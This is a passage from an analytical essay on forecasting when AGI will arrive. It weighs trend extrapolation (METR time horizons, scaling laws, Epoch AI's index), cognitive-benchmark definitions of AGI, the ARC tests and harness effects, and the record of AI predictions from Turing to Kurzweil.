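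Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason not to treat every doubling as equal. He dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the flat range between 2023 and early 2025, so a doubling time estimated from data that includes those years may make later doublings look easier than they are.

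### What happens when the architecture changes

Forecasting from a trend assumes that the trend will continue when developers change the design. If it won't, the forecaster needs to know about designs.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, gives evidence for both sides. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in order and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. LSTMs predicted the early words of a passage as well as transformers did, but their predictions stopped improving after about a hundred words or parts of words, while those of transformers kept improving. The gap between the two designs therefore grew as the models got larger. A forecaster who had extended the LSTM trend would have been too pessimistic about language models. Smaller design changes hardly mattered.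 A transformer with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the prediction error of one with 48 narrow layers.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), by Yi Tay and colleagues at Google, compared ten architectures trained at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best architecture at one size was often not the best at another. The ordinary transformer improved most consistently with size, even though other designs beat it at some sizes. A small test of a new architecture can therefore mislead, and knowing the design in detail is of limited use without measurements close to the scale that matters.

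In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions had made AI training more efficient. An earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Gundlach's team removed important improvements one at a time from small models and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. When they added other improvements from the literature, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

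They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. When they extrapolated to the largest models, they could explain a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Over eleven years, a factor of 100 is about 1.5 times a year, while a factor of 6,930 is about 2.2 times a year. The same inventions therefore give quite different rates of algorithmic progress for small and large models.

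These results weaken the comparison with Moore's law, because much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from one change of architecture. They also suggest that progress looked steady because the new architecture helped more as developers used more computation, so its benefits arrived gradually over years of scaling up. A forecaster watching only measured performance could have followed that growth without understanding transformers, but someone in 2016 would have had little reason to expect it. Someone extrapolating today is assuming either that the transformer has more of this growth left or that another invention will replace it soon enough to continue the trend.

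### A trend that changed slope

A more recent change of method affected many tests at once, so it is easiest to see in an index. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks, although few models have taken all of them. It assumes that each model has one level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI searches for the values that best match all the known scores. A model that gets 50% on a hard test can rank above one that gets 90% on an easy test, as long as other models have taken both tests. The units are arbitrary, as with temperature, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing two models' scores at 130 and 150.

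Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The speedup came around the time of the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Progress continued through the change, as the trend view predicts, but a score that looked ten years away at the old rate was a little over five years away at the new one.

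The size of the change depends partly on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks may show which of two models is better but not by how much. If so, rescaling the top of the index could make the acceleration look larger or smaller. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three different metrics, so a quirk of one scale is a less likely explanation. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth metric, WeirdML V2, which tests machine learning on unusual data, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier scores for comparison.

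Some people expected the faster pace to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' computing power and developers could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly.

At Anthropic, progress instead seems to have sped up again. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's internal data and found that its benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in AI development, but considers that share very uncertain. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before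 October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The acceleration is harder to see from public models alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that they could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading, and he puts the finding several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. The public has to trust METR on this to some extent, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

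The arrival of reasoning models is good evidence that trends survive new training methods within deep learning, but much weaker evidence that the trends would survive the paradigm change Byrnes expects. This is because reasoning models are still neural networks, and most are still transformers.

### How well extrapolation has worked elsewhere

In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested extrapolation on the past costs of 53 technologies other than AI, including transistors and solar panels. For many past dates, they took the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years, extended it by up to twenty years, and compared the resulting forecasts with actual costs.

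Their model assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock. In the simplest version, the typical error after τ years is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of years the forecaster used to estimate the trend. The first term grows because new shocks accumulate. The second grows faster, because a forecaster who has misjudged the trend repeats that mistake every year. Farmer and Lafond also found that shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, which makes the errors larger. For solar panels, whose costs fell by about 10% a year with a K of about 0.15, this gives:

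| Years ahead | Typical error if shocks are independent | Typical error with correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a factor of 1.6 | a factor of 1.8 |
| 10 | a factor of 2.3 | a factor of 2.9 |
| 20 | a factor of 4.5 | a factor of 7 |

These errors are large, but the model predicted their size. After Farmer and Lafond adjusted for each technology's K, the errors for different technologies and forecast lengths followed nearly the same distribution, close to the one they had derived. Their forecasts were calibrated even though they used no information about how the technologies worked. This is the strongest evidence so far against the strict thesis as a general claim about technology.

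The formula also gives a rough idea of how precise a date can be. Technologies that improved faster tended to have larger shocks, and K was typically about three quarters of the yearly trend, although solar panels were more erratic. If the same holds for time horizons, dividing the error by the trend gives an error in years of about 0.75 × √(τ + τ²/m). With five years of data, a forecast that models will reach month-long tasks in 14 months has a typical error of about 11 months, even if the starting point is exactly right. A date five years away has a typical error of about two years and five months. Forecasts with errors this size are still useful, but they don't justify assigning an 80% probability to a single year.

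AI forecasts may well do worse. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, so their results don't show how often an expected trend fails to appear. They measured costs, which have an obvious unit, and the time horizon has grown far faster than any of those costs fell. The model also treats a change of slope as a chance run of shocks, though new designs can change a slope abruptly. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 13-fold in the six years to October 2007, and about 900-fold in the next four, after laboratories switched to a new generation of machines.

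### Would the trend have survived a different history?

When there are too few cases for statistics, Armstrong and Sotala suggest examining trends like this with a counterfactual resiliency check. Extending a trend without knowing its causes assumes that everything the model leaves out doesn't matter much. To test this assumption, the forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently, changing only things the model ignores, and asks whether the trend would still have appeared.

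Armstrong and Sotala check a model by the economist Robin Hanson against other beliefs about history. The model uses the dates of past economic revolutions to estimate when the next one is due, which treats the date of the Industrial Revolution as more or less inevitable. Someone who believes that Protestantism was essential to the Industrial Revolution, and that it spread only because of Martin Luther, can't also accept the model. Hanson's model conflicts with many other plausible beliefs about history too. The check reveals a hidden assumption in the model so that people can debate it. It doesn't show who is right about Luther, and Armstrong and Sotala don't use it to reject models.

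METR's trend does not include architecture, money or training methods, so a forecaster can imagine changing any of them. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that large language models would have improved much more slowly if nobody at Google had published the transformer in 2017, unless someone else had soon found a similar design. It seems fairly likely that someone would have, because researchers were already using attention, but that is a belief about the history of architectures. If ChatGPT had flopped and investors had withheld their money, developers would have trained smaller models, and the horizon would probably have taken longer to double.

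If reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had disappointed in 2024, time horizons would probably still have grown, but perhaps at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. If so, the direction of the trend was fairly safe, but its recent speed depended on the success of a new training method. Someone who expects AI to complete month-long tasks in 10 months instead of 24 is assuming that this method, or a replacement, will keep working as well as it did in 2024 and 2025.

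## Do cognitive benchmarks show how far away AGI is?

METR's trend can't give a date for AGI by itself, because nobody knows what time horizon an AGI would have. Cognitive benchmarks might solve this problem. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out what mental abilities people have. Testers can therefore check which of these abilities an AI system has, and forecasters can ask when AI will have the rest.

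A test can support a predicted date for AGI only if it measures the abilities that matter for general intelligence, its scores mean the same thing from year to year, and there is a known score that counts as AGI. Few tests meet all three conditions. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for instance, the first GPT-4 scores about 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162. These scores are on the same scale, but nobody knows what score would count as AGI.

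### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale with an endpoint, where a score of 100% means AGI. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. A full score requires mastery of everything on the test, which is more than a college degree guarantees. However, the test leaves out physical and specialised job skills, so an AI could score 100% and still be unable to do many people's jobs. AGI by this definition is therefore an easier target than HLMI.

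The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and gave each 10% of the total score.

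| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Full marks if the pace continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | early 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | already reached |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | already reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | August 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | late 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | never |
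| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | early 2029 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | early 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | never |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **early 2029** |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling the name of someone met yesterday or an address from earlier in the day. This ability is close to the continual learning that Sutton thinks language models lack. Users can partly get around the problem by giving a model a very long text to work from. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and think it becomes too expensive and unreliable for work that builds on weeks of experience.

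It is less clear that these are the right abilities to test in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed CHC theory independently of AI, but that somebody still had to choose how to adapt and weight the tests and what score to certify as AGI. The theory's good record with people doesn't show that those choices are right.

The theory also describes how abilities go together in people. Someone who can explain the Congress of Vienna can nearly always remember what a friend told them yesterday, so an examiner doesn't need to test their memory. But GPT-5 got nine points out of ten for general knowledge and none for memory storage. An AI with full marks may therefore lack some untested abilities that a person with full marks would have.

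### A straight line through two scores

The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At the same pace, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, so the score would reach 100% in early 2029.

Two scores are weak evidence for 2029. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the scores don't show whether progress is speeding up, slowing down or erratic. Farmer and Lafond could estimate how wrong their cost forecasts would be only because they had many years of data.

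The abilities that make up the total also improved at very different rates. The last column of the table extrapolates each ability's progress separately, giving dates that range from August 2026 to never. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve at all, and they account for 23 of the 43 missing points. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from mathematics, reading and writing, which already have full marks and can't add any more. Another ten came from seeing and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 couldn't do at all.

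The date also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The line would reach 100% in late 2029 if memory storage counted double, or in mid-2028 if speed didn't count.

A third score would help, but nobody seems to have published one for a 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on their published figures.

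### How hard is each missing piece?

A forecaster can instead consider what it would take to close each gap. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), whose co-author Adam Khoja also worked on the definition, does this for the abilities on which GPT-5 lost many points. It classifies each necessary advance as ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" about as big as the first reasoning models, or a paradigm shift as big as the transformer.

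They expect ordinary engineering to close almost all the gaps, and some of their evidence is good. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with 88.9% for the average person. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models gave false answers much less often, which suggests that developers already know how to reduce the problem. Models also scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text, so they probably had trouble seeing the pictures, not reasoning about them.

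Khoja and Hiscott's case is weaker for intuitive physics. They say they wouldn't be surprised if general progress raised scores a lot on IntPhys 2, Meta's test of whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. The best models did only slightly better than chance. LeCun thinks this kind of understanding needs a different design, and a score near chance is consistent with either view.

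The exception is memory storage, which they think needs a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift. They note that AI companies are spending heavily on the problem, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested letting models update their own weights while they work.

Khoja gives a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 a company will have publicly released a model that scores above 95%, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with no points for memory storage can't score more than 90%, so his forecast requires this breakthrough. In the formula Alexander uses for Lindy's law, the chance of a breakthrough depends heavily on its size. The first reasoning models were about a year old when Khoja made his forecast, so the formula gives a 74% chance of another advance that big by the end of 2028. If the missing idea is as big as the transformer, which was then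 eight years old, the chance is 28%. Both figures are probably too high for a memory breakthrough, because the next big advance might be in something else.

Khoja and Hiscott's sorting improves on the straight line because it separates the gaps that are closing from those that aren't. But their claim that memory storage needs a breakthrough as big as reasoning models comes from their beliefs about how developers might change the design, not from the scores.

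### What a zero does to the average

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could be misleading. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single score but changes the average so that strengths can't fully make up for weaknesses.

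Suppose a system scores 60% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, is 54%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result 0%. Both belong to a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The s values are the ten scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalises weak abilities even more. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%. The GPT-5 total he used, 58%, comes from an earlier version of the definition paper and differs only slightly from the later total.

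A straight line through 7% and 24% reaches 100% in 2036, seven years later than the line through the ordinary averages. The dates differ only because the same two models' scores were combined in a different way.

Fourati's measure also depends heavily on how it treats zeros. He replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which raises the geometric mean from 0% to 16% in the example with nine scores of 60%. Using 1% of full marks instead would raise it to 40%, and nobody can measure an ability precisely enough to choose between the two values.

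Fourati argues that his figure is more realistic than 58% because versions of GPT-5 scored only about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test. This isn't very convincing, because the two percentages measure different things, so there is no reason they should match.

He is right that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however good its mathematics is. But this makes his measure better for deciding whether a system is AGI than for predicting when one will be. If the tenth ability in the example rose from zero to 10%, the arithmetic mean would rise by one point, while the geometric mean would jump from 0% to 50%, so someone following the geometric mean might see no progress for years before that jump.

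### Which people to compare with

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind say that earlier tests don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework also has ten parts, but different ones: perception, generation (of speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. The researchers measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. The two teams therefore disagree about what to include, although both relied on research into human cognition.

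The main improvement is in the human baseline. Burnell and colleagues want a large sample of adults, representative of those who have at least finished upper secondary school, to do the same tasks as the AI with the same instructions and tools. Testers would then report what percentage of these people the AI outperforms on each of the ten faculties. They would also keep the tasks private and have outsiders check the results.

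Forecasters still have to choose which percentage counts as AGI. Requiring a system to be above the median on all ten faculties is a higher standard than matching an average person, because few people would meet it. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, which would be much harder to build. A forecast for one standard could be off by years for the other.

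The framework can't yet support any predicted date for AGI, because Burnell and colleagues illustrate it only with hypothetical systems. They say good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### The ARC tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that high scores on familiar tasks are poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can achieve them with enough training data or by programming in the solution. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

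To measure this, he made a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. A straight line through those scores would have reached 75% around 2080. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%.

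Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation released harder puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, and models soon made progress on those too. In March 2026 they released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people could solve all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37%.

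The scoring made the gap look larger than it was. Each level's score is the number of actions a good human player needs divided by the number the AI needs, with the result squared and capped at 100%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A model could therefore improve a great deal while its score stayed close to zero.

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the test as an early warning of AGI and reported Chollet's view that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards it. The rise came within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and manages what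 it can remember from earlier steps.

The 62.7% comes from the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses two features that OpenAI designed, one that preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and one that compresses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with this harness, 34 points higher than its best result with the standard one. Many reports, including TNW's, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. OpenAI had reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the same two features tripled its scores.

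The two results differ mainly because of memory. The 62.7% figure is the better measure of whether the model itself can decide what to remember. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and people will use them together. They admit that this is a bit like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids, which can hide a missing ability. A forecaster has to choose one of these standards before drawing a trend, because switching harness can add 37 points in a day.

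Even with the choice most favourable to Astra, the test didn't provide a score that counts as AGI. ARC Prize says Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, but is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had said from the start that mastering the games wouldn't prove AGI, and it is now planning its next tests.

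### Keeping the scale the same

The ARC tests show why it is hard to measure AI on one scale for long. When models master a test, their scores stop rising and researchers write a harder one. The new scores then begin near zero, although the models haven't got worse. A forecaster will therefore think AGI is far away or already here depending on whether they look only at the newest test or only at the old ones.

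This happens even to tests that experts have made as hard as they can. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects, and the best model scored 8.3% at its launch. Its creators thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 48.4% by February 2026, compared with about 90% for human experts. The creators' estimate was slightly too optimistic but far more accurate than a guess based on the launch scores would have been. The rapid rise in scores also shows that such a test remains useful for only a short time.

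Contamination can also raise a model's score. If the model saw the test questions, or very similar ones, during training, it can score higher without any improvement in the ability being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend checking for this by rewording questions or using new ones. They also describe the tasks in general terms instead of fixing the questions, so testers can replace old questions with better ones, but they accept that different people may then give the same system different scores. This keeps the test useful for longer but makes an exact trend harder to measure.

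The single-author preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) tried to combine the public evidence into a forecast and concluded that the evidence had too many gaps. Of the 62 AI systems he selected, Costa found estimates of training computation for 43 and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven had both. Most of the closed systems lacked a computation estimate, and METR had measured none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose developers publish the trained parameters. A forecast that combined Cotra's approach with METR's would therefore rely on only seven systems, which are not a representative sample.

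Costa also collected 71 quantitative findings, 52 of which (73%) came from METR's time-horizon work. Any mistake in METR's tasks would affect many of these 52 in the same way, so they can't count as independent confirmations of a trend. The percentages depend on which systems and findings Costa selected, and he says they don't describe the whole field.

Costa checked the effect of METR's change of test suite by comparing the same seven systems on both versions. A doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), which fits the shorter doubling time METR found after the change. Part of what looks like faster progress can therefore come from changing the tasks. Costa estimates that detecting a smaller distortion of 10% would take about 31 systems.

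He thinks forecasting is still possible despite these problems. He wants forecasters to name the test version, harness and computing budget, explain how they connected old scores to new ones, and try their method on past data. None of this requires them to know the architecture of the first AGI.

### Missing abilities and missing designs

A defender of the strict thesis could reasonably object that even a perfect test can show that a system lacks an ability without showing whether its design could ever acquire it. In 2023 GPT-4 scored zero for both on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage. Two years later GPT-5 scored seven out of ten for reasoning and still zero for storage. A forecaster with only the 2023 scores would have had no reason to expect reasoning to improve first. Someone who also knew how the models worked might have noticed that developers could train them to reason for longer,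 whereas storing new experiences seemed to require changing the model after training.

One reply is to treat the abilities on which GPT-4 scored zero as a reference class. There were four, and three of them improved within 29 months. Laplace's rule of succession gives a two in three chance that another such ability will improve over a similar period. This calculation uses no knowledge of design, but it is based on only four cases. Two of the improvements came from adding vision and hearing, which other AI systems already had. The fourth ability, memory storage, didn't improve, so it may well be harder than the others.

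Knowing more about AI systems doesn't guarantee a better forecast. ARC Prize's researchers designed the games and knew a lot about how AI systems fail. They expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even after learning to complete the games, but Astra's results contradicted this within six months.

A better reply is that a test of a missing ability works whatever the model's design. ARC Prize didn't need to know how OpenAI had built Astra to see that it had learned to explore unfamiliar games. If a model suddenly scored five points for memory storage, that would be strong evidence that the main obstacle in Khoja and Hiscott's forecast was disappearing, and forecasters could move their dates earlier even if the developer kept its method secret.

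They might not have much time to do so. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose from 0.37% to 62.7% in less than six months. Until a similar rise begins for memory storage, its score of zero is compatible with a solution next year or in twenty years. A forecaster can allow for both by giving a wide range of dates, but to give a narrow range, they would need some other reason to think the missing idea is close.

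## The record of predictions made before 2010

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. Some forecasters had helped write the leading programs of their day and knew exactly what those programs could do. If that kind of knowledge makes a date credible, their dates should have been accurate.

### Turing's sixty programmers

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

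Turing also roughly estimated the work involved. He thought the program would take up about a billion binary digits, and that he could write about a thousand digits a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50). KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* describes his proposed shortcut of programming something like a child's mind and educating it with rewards and punishments.

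No program met his standard by 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a character, and found that people picked it as the human in 73% of five-minute tests. Turing's date was about 25 years too early, which is reasonably good for a fifty-year forecast made when only a handful of computers existed. The machine that succeeded was closer to his educated child than to a program written by hand, and it was much bigger than he expected. Even GPT-3, from 2020, needs nearly three thousand times as many binary digits of storage as he allowed.

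### What Simon and Newell had seen

Few people in 1957 knew more about working AI programs than Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the printed version of a talk Simon gave to operations researchers in November 1957, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

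Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts that show what Herbert Simon and Allen Newell based their predictions on. With J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs of theorems in logic. Other people's programs could learn to tell two written characters apart, play fairly good checkers, compose music with the counterpoint of Palestrina, and design small electric motors to a customer's specifications. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

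A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about the chess program behind the prediction and remembers laughing at it, "because I knew too much about chess". The speaker may be remembering their own foresight generously, but the story suggests that Simon and Newell misjudged the difficulty of chess more than the abilities of their program. The design they knew was also not the one that eventually won. Their program looked at a few promising moves, as a person does, while Deep Blue, the 1997 winner, examined about 200 million positions a second.

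Russell and Norvig predicted progress in computer chess much more accurately than Simon and Newell did, by extending a line through past ratings. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they had thirty years of ratings and were predicting only two years ahead, while Simon and Newell had no ratings and were predicting ten years ahead. Still, in this case a long series of measurements was more useful than inside knowledge.

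A correct forecast of when a computer would master chess would not have shown when AGI would arrive. Some early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, according to histories that Muehlhauser reviewed for Open Philanthropy in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). Deep Blue played great chess but could do nothing else. Newell had found similar limits in his own programs long before Deep Blue, and he increasingly worked on the inflexibility that kept them from growing into a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997).

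Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. Writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which makes it due in 1980. He doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This defence only partly works, because a worker can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine does better, as long as the machine is more useful elsewhere. Simon did not predict that machines would do every task more cheaply, as AI Impacts' definition requires, but he did expect them to be capable of every task, which they were not by 1980.

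### Good's guesses and Minsky's generation

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, changed his prediction several times between 1959 and 1970. In 1959 he guessed that, if anyone built a really useful artificial brain within a century, it would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 for the explosion of progress that he expected such a machine to cause. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before 2000. By 1970 his date was about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

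Armstrong and Sotala list Good's 1962 prediction of 1978 among those based only on the forecaster's feelings. Good did give an argument with it. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but only about a million of those years to develop the human form, so he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. This argument identifies the hardest part of the work but gives no reason for choosing 1978. In his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good wrote that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of human thought, so he was predicting the date of an insight that he knew was missing.

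Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation." He cited programs that played games, learned to play them, and handled some mathematics and ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his prediction had clearly failed by the end of the 1990s.

In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine making a much bolder forecast, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky probably didn't say this. He denied it, and Darrach made other errors in the article. He called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth.

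Minsky later said that at the time he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981. McCarthy had certainly become cautious by then. Moravec recalled that McCarthy founded his Stanford laboratory in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, but by 1972 McCarthy thought nobody could know how long it would take, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing. This view is close to the strict thesis.

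### Dates from computer speeds

Later forecasters relied less on what programs could do and more on how fast computers were improving. Moravec took this approach in the 1988 calculation that Yudkowsky used against Cotra. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

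The inventor Ray Kurzweil also extended exponential trends in computing in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. GPT-4.5 has arguably done so already in five-minute conversations. But Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has much stricter rules, under which judges interview each candidate for two hours.

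Kurzweil's book also contains many predictions for 2009, which offer a rare chance to check a forecaster's method on shorter-term questions. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split these predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge as many as they could. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 judgements, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the volunteers couldn't classify the rest.

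Armstrong and colleagues call it impressive that 42% of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions were at least weakly true, because many were quite specific. It is hard to be sure how impressive this is, since nobody asked other people in 1999 to judge the same predictions. In his own reviews, Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his trends deserve more trust than his judgement, because he doesn't seem to learn much from his mistakes. They trust only his trends in computing. His wider law, that evolution and technology accelerate together, fails their counterfactual check because a second, worse Black Death could easily have delayed modern technology.

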